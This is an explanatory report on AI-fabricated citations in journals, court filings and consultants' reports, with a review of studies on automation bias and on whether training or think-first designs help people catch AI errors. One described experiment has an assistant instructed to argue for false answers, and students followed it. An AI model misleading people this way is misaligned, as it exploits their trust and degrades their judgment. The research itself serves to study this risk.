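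Another hidden problem is citations of real works that do not support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them". Zhao and colleagues also consider them more common and harder to find than invented ones. Domain expertise should help more here, but no audit has yet measured whether it does.

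### Have newer models stopped inventing references?

Late in 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that fabricated references "may be a thing of the past". There is good evidence of a large improvement. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated this test with newer systems. Invented works were rare in answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but some other models still produced them.

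*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results from a harder test of whether models without web search supply accurate references. Among the five models released in 2026, 35% of responses were fabricated and only 32% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, but it answered only about half the prompts, so the rate among the references it supplied was about twice its overall rate.

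The two results can both be right because they come from different models and different tasks. A model writing a general review can cite works that are well covered in its training data, while a model asked for a particular biomedical reference may have to guess or decline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds that web search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. An author who uses a leading model with search should now see few invented references, but one who uses a small or older model without search may still see many.

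Published papers will take time to reflect the improvement. Biomedical journals typically take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so the papers in the *Lancet* audit's last weeks came from authors using the models of 2025. Fabricated references already in print will also remain unless publishers correct them. They may not mislead later models much, since the models in the 26-model test usually invented new references instead of repeating ones already in circulation. But an author can still pass on a fabricated reference without using AI, by copying it from an earlier paper.

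## AI errors in court filings and consultants' reports

Opposing lawyers in a lawsuit have a strong reason to check citations, because they can gain an advantage by showing that a cited case does not exist. Scientific reviewers gain little by finding a false reference, and they rarely look up the references an author cites.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. In 2023, the injured passenger's lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers identified the fake cases, according to Louisiana Law Blog (2023). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes how the passenger's lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. Like the consultants who asked GPT-4 to defend its recommendation, they had sought confirmation from the tool that made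 the error. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### Who appears in the court records

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually false citations. It listed 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two thirds are from the United States, where Charlotin can get court information more easily.

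The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. Vaquill, an AI vendor, reported that his total was 2,184 on October 10, so he added 150 cases in the next six weeks. He lists only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases seem to belong to earlier quarters.

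Older tests did not show steady improvement in the models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of false case citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has released several newer models since, so Charlotin may be right about 2026. The test also counted only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, so a model could do well on it and still misdescribe real cases.

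In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed the database's US cases up to October 2025. People representing themselves accounted for 160 cases and lawyers for 114. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved in the lawyers' cases, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

These counts don't show which group makes errors more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. Lawyers had the higher rate of detected errors if they filed fewer than about 71% as many AI-assisted documents as self-represented people did (114 divided by 160). If lawyers filed more than that, self-represented people had the higher rate.

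Researchers have estimated only some of the figures needed to compare self-represented people with lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that software flagged AI-written text in 13.9% of recent federal complaints that self-represented people wrote without a standard form. Such estimates depend on the software's accuracy, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes a related paper for relying on a detector whose accuracy benchmark did not include legal text. The comparison would also require the same figure for lawyers.

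The same problem affects the comparison by firm size. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up most of the list even if lawyers at large firms were just as careless. Large firms may also have more staff to remove errors before filing. The database does not show how many errors lawyers removed, so it cannot be used to calculate a catch rate for any group.

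A case also enters the database only if somebody notices the error and the court discusses it, so a group whose opponents rarely check its citations will look more careful than it is.

### A large firm's emergency motion

In April 2026, the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for liquidators trying to secure the assets of companies linked to the Prince Group. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner who co-heads the firm's global restructuring practice, wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) said that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had alerted it to the errors.

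Dietderich attached roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026). They fixed wrong volume and page numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Some of the errors were probably human, since Dietderich wrote that some appeared to result at least partly from "manual error". He did not label each one, so even this unusually detailed record does not give an exact number of AI errors.

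At least one error concerned the legal basis for the request. The original motion claimed that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code allows a court to grant relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without first hearing the other side. The corrected version drops this claim. Glenn's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* reports that Boies Schiller's clients had objected that the Code does not say this. The court later granted the corrected motion.

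A lack of legal knowledge probably does not explain this mistake, since a bankruptcy lawyer could have read the section in minutes. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and told them in the training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that nobody had followed the firm's AI policies when preparing the motion, and that the firm's separate review of legal citations had also missed the errors, but he did not explain who had skipped which check.

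Boies Schiller had made similar mistakes itself. ABA Journal's *Citation errors and hallucinated case turn up in Boies Schiller brief* reports that one of the firm's partners apologized in September 2025 for AI-related errors in a brief against the Church of Scientology. The church's lawyers had found misdescribed cases and one that did not exist. The partner admitted that he personally had not checked the citations. This suggests that a firm able to find such errors in an opponent's work can miss them in its own. Different partners handled the two lawsuits, so the comparison does not show whether the same is true of individual lawyers.

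Experience with AI does not guarantee that a lawyer will catch its errors either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a document that attributed false quotations to real cases. When he learned of the problem, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

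### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, or about US$290,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The report, which DEWR published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a judgment in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a real Federal Court case about the automated recovery of welfare debts.

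Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He told the Associated Press that he first noticed a book supposedly by a law professor at his university. He had never heard of it, and its title did not fit her field. Rudge alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). When a journalist contacted the department, a deputy secretary asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day, according to emails released by DEWR. DEWR's staff presumably knew the penalty system well, but the department had published the report with the errors in it.

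DEWR put Deloitte's revised version online on October 3. Deloitte had removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), and disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee and sent the department a written apology. DEWR replaced the revised version with another corrected version in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

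Rudge argued that nobody could trust the report's recommendations, because Deloitte had based them on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology", as quoted in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*. The false references alone do not prove this, since consultants can test an IT system properly and still let an AI fill in the footnotes. But readers cannot easily tell which parts of the report the consultants checked, so a false footnote is a good reason to ask for evidence behind the rest.

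Other consulting reports have had similar problems. A second Deloitte report, on a shortage of nurses and doctors in a Canadian province, cited fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). In 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that it had published in October 2025. GPTZero, which also scanned the NeurIPS papers, had examined the report's 45 citations and found fabricated and garbled ones (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). PwC is also believed to have published several such reports between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*.

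### Expertise, motive and looking things up

Many of the lawyers who made these errors were experts, as were the lawyers who found them. The two sides differed more in their reasons for checking than in their expertise. Opposing lawyers already have to read the cited cases to answer them, so checking whether a case exists takes almost no extra work. Every error they find also weakens the other side's argument.

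Lawyers who sign a filing have a reason to check it too, because they are responsible for its contents. But a fine may be too small to change their behavior. If a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a draft contains a fabricated case, a $5,000 fine adds an expected cost of only $50, even if the error is certain to be caught. That would pay for a few minutes of the lawyer's time. A scandal hurts a large firm far more than a fine does, but Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers still missed the errors. Each person working on a filing may assume that somebody else has checked it.

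Rudge's discovery depended more on subject knowledge. He could tell that the book was implausible before looking it up, whereas most readers would have seen an ordinary footnote. A search was then enough to confirm the problem. GPTZero, which had a commercial motive, could find false references in KPMG's report without a specialist in the report's subject.

Other errors take more than a search to find. Liu and colleagues distinguish citations to nonexistent or misnamed cases from wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false descriptions of what a court decided. A reader can find an altered quotation by comparing it word for word with the decision, but recognizing a false description is more likely to require legal training.

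The software that Liu and colleagues tested could not replace that reader. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5, now several generations old, look for them. It caught 84% of the errors in the full test set, which also included case descriptions written by AI, but its F1 score of 0.55 implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained errors. In ordinary filings with fewer errors, a larger share of its flags would be false.

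Judges are trained to understand the cases and have a duty to get the law right, but they have many cases to decide and no side to defend. Liu and colleagues cite courts that complain about the time they waste on false citations. Pfefferkorn's sample includes errors that opposing lawyers reported and errors that courts found themselves, but she does not count them separately. Even separate counts would leave out the briefs that opposing lawyers or judges read without noticing anything wrong.

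A consultant's report usually has no opponent looking for errors in it. Sullivan & Cromwell learned of its errors a week after filing the motion, whereas KPMG's report had been public for about eight months when the press reported its false citations. Rudge raised the alarm about Deloitte's report after only about a month, but no one had assigned him to check it. Many consultants' reports and internal memos never become public. Their only readers may be clients who want to use the conclusions and have neither an opponent's motive to look for errors nor a specialist's knowledge of where to look.

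## Does teaching people how AI fails help them catch its errors?

Sullivan & Cromwell's mandatory AI training did not keep AI errors out of its emergency motion. The training may have prevented errors in other filings, but nobody knows how many. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not. They have tried letting people practice with a system that fails, warning them, teaching them about AI, and making them think before they see the AI's advice.

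### Practice with an aid that fails

In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check each diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, flow rates and other readings. During training, the researchers exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses and only told the others that the aid might fail.

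*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports that participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses from the aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. The reported benefit was more checking, which does not necessarily mean fewer wrong repairs.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 23 engineering students. They told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students knew it had. In the test, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

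| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors, at least at first, but not commission errors. The groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up. The students who received only a warning had almost caught up by the second unreported fault, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. But such a failure is hard to ignore when a spacecraft cabin runs short of oxygen, whereas a contract missing from a memo may never be noticed.

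Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at every reading they needed to refute it, but one in five had looked at all the relevant readings and still ordered the wrong repair.

Bahner and colleagues do not report how often students overruled correct diagnoses, so d′ and c cannot be calculated from their results. Some evidence suggests that practice made students check more carefully, not just object sooner. While everything seemed normal, the group with practice requested about a third more information than the other group (19 clicks a minute against 14).

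*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, states that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training may be unable to eliminate the bias, but practice did reduce the one kind of error that students had practiced on. If the same is true of documents, lawyers who train on fabricated cases will learn to look up citations but may not get better at noticing a missing contract.

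### Warnings

All the students in the Berlin experiment received a warning, and about three quarters of them still followed the wrong diagnosis. The warning was not enough, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so it does not show whether the warning had any effect. Skitka's flight simulation included such a comparison, and telling students that they must verify the aid's advice made no difference to their errors.

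A general warning does not identify which outputs are wrong. It can improve discernment only by making people look more closely, and otherwise may just make them more skeptical of every output. None of these experiments on automated aids reports both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, so their results cannot distinguish better discernment from blanket skepticism.

### Courses on AI

Courses in AI literacy go further than a warning, usually covering how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of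 the physicians to unchanged recommendations and the other half to a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnoses and reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three would have been about 28 points.

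The trial did not test whether the AI course helped physicians catch errors, because both groups had taken it. Its conclusion that errors misled "even" AI-trained physicians therefore doesn't show that the course failed. Flawed advice lowered the trained physicians' scores by about 14 points. If it would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 points, the training prevented almost a third of the damage; if by 14, the training achieved nothing; and if by 8, it made matters worse. To find out which is true, researchers would need to give sound advice to some physicians and flawed advice to others, among both the trained and the untrained, and compare how much the flawed advice lowered each group's scores.

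Other recent medical studies have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ended in May 2025, in which all 60 participants had received training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 less accurate.

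Students in both of these groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They evidently knew that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. They recommend combining lessons on AI with practice cases and discussion led by teachers. The effect of the lecture alone is unknown because every student had heard it.

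In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin asked whether lessons about machine learning change how much the general public relies on a model. A change in reliance doesn't by itself show whether people have become better at spotting errors. Suppose a lesson reduces the share of a model's wrong predictions that people follow from 60% to 40%, but also reduces the share of right predictions they follow from 80% to 63%. Their d′ would still be about 0.59, so the lesson would have lowered their criterion for rejecting a prediction without making them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

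There is therefore little evidence on whether general courses on AI help people find its errors. The prompting overview in the BCG experiment was associated with worse answers, but it was too brief to show what a longer course would do.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

An alternative to training people beforehand is to change the order in which they work, so that they can form their own view before the AI's answer influences them. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. They come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis serves the same purpose.

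In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's suggestion immediately, with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but it failed to recognize the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted to see it.

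People followed 64% of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove when the suggestions appeared immediately, and 48% with the think-first designs. We can use their overall accuracy to calculate the share of right suggestions they rejected.

| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 36% | 28% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
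| Think-first designs | 52% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The think-first designs made people more willing to object and may also have improved their discernment. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, because the gain of 0.27 in d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.16. Some participants with the button may also never have looked at the suggestion, in which case they did not reject it.

Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient hardly changed, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with the think-first designs. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% people achieved on the same meals without AI. When the AI was right, the designs lowered the share from about 72% to 67%. If these rates held elsewhere, the designs would improve accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong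 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points. They could still be worthwhile if missing an error did much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so it is unclear whether people have to commit to an answer or only need to slow down. The benefit was larger for participants who said they enjoy demanding thinking, possibly because they were more likely to use the extra time to think. The published averages imply that their d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, compared with a rise from about 0.2 to 0.3 for the other participants.

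Participants handled wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off in earlier research. It warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make their work worse. Employers who introduce such a step should therefore expect staff to look for ways around it.

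Buçinca and colleagues tested laypeople on a task that needs only everyday knowledge of food. Experts might gain more from forming their own view first, since it is more likely to be right. But the dermatology physicians who answered before seeing a language model's advice still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Most people learn about AI by using it rather than by taking a course. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues measured what people learned from watching an AI tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

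The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five, a total drop of 22%. If participants expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, a turn was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a drop of 44%, twice the drop in bids. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have expected different results from those in the demonstration.

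Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but they lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Participants bid before they saw any output, so the experiment measured their willingness to use the tool, not their ability to find its mistakes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying error detection. Undergraduates answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, right or wrong. Depending on the condition, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned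 the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who got no feedback followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as often as one that had been right every time, even though the instructions had told them that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically. In a questionnaire afterwards, these students rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the reliable one, but this awareness had not affected how often they followed it.

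Feedback made students more cautious but did not help them tell true answers from false ones. The assistant's fifth answer was true for about half of them. Across the three groups with feedback, students accepted 76% of the true fifth answers and 82% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of −0.21, not statistically different from guessing. The assistant's track record changed only how readily students objected. If d′ is treated as zero, their c was about 1.6 after four right answers and 0.3 after four wrong ones, where a higher c means less readiness to object. Their accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

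The students did better on the first question, before the assistant had a track record. Those who disagreed with it accepted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones, for a d′ of 0.82 and a c of 0.59. Jones and colleagues had chosen the first four questions from those on which each student felt most confident, and the fifth from those on which the student felt least confident. Students could thus tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent when they had a firm view, but not when they were unsure, and feedback about the assistant did not make up for their uncertainty.

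Feedback can even make people more vulnerable to an assistant's errors if the assistant has a good record. In a further experiment, with 420 students, the assistant's last answer was always false and contradicted a right answer that the student was very sure of. After four right answers from the assistant, 67% of students gave up their own answer if they had received feedback, compared with 38% without feedback. After four wrong answers, 21% gave it up with feedback and 48% without. A professional who has checked an AI's work many times and found it sound is in the same position as the students who received feedback on four right answers.

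These percentages are weak evidence of how often people follow bad advice at work, because ordinary assistants do not have instructions to mislead people and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5. The comparison between students with and without feedback is more likely to apply to work, because the assistant had the same instructions in both cases.

People at work may also have a clue that these students lacked. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin) found in three experiments that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by whether it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by having every assistant agree with the student on two of the first four questions. Agreement should be more useful to people with domain expertise, because their confident answers are more often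 right. People who are confidently wrong will trust an AI that shares their mistake and distrust one that corrects it.

### Learning a skill with AI

If finding errors depends on knowing the subject, it matters whether novices who rely on AI still learn the subject. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write the entire solution. All of them took a quiz without AI straight afterwards, and the assisted programmers averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown. Assisted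 programmers who asked the AI to explain code or concepts did much better on the quiz than those who left the coding or debugging to it, but they chose their own approach, so they may already have been keener learners. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience and were novices only in this library, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, while those who had reasoned more on their own improved more. Neither experiment asked people to review an AI's work, but a programmer who cannot diagnose a fault in a short quiz question is unlikely to find the same fault in a long program that an AI wrote.
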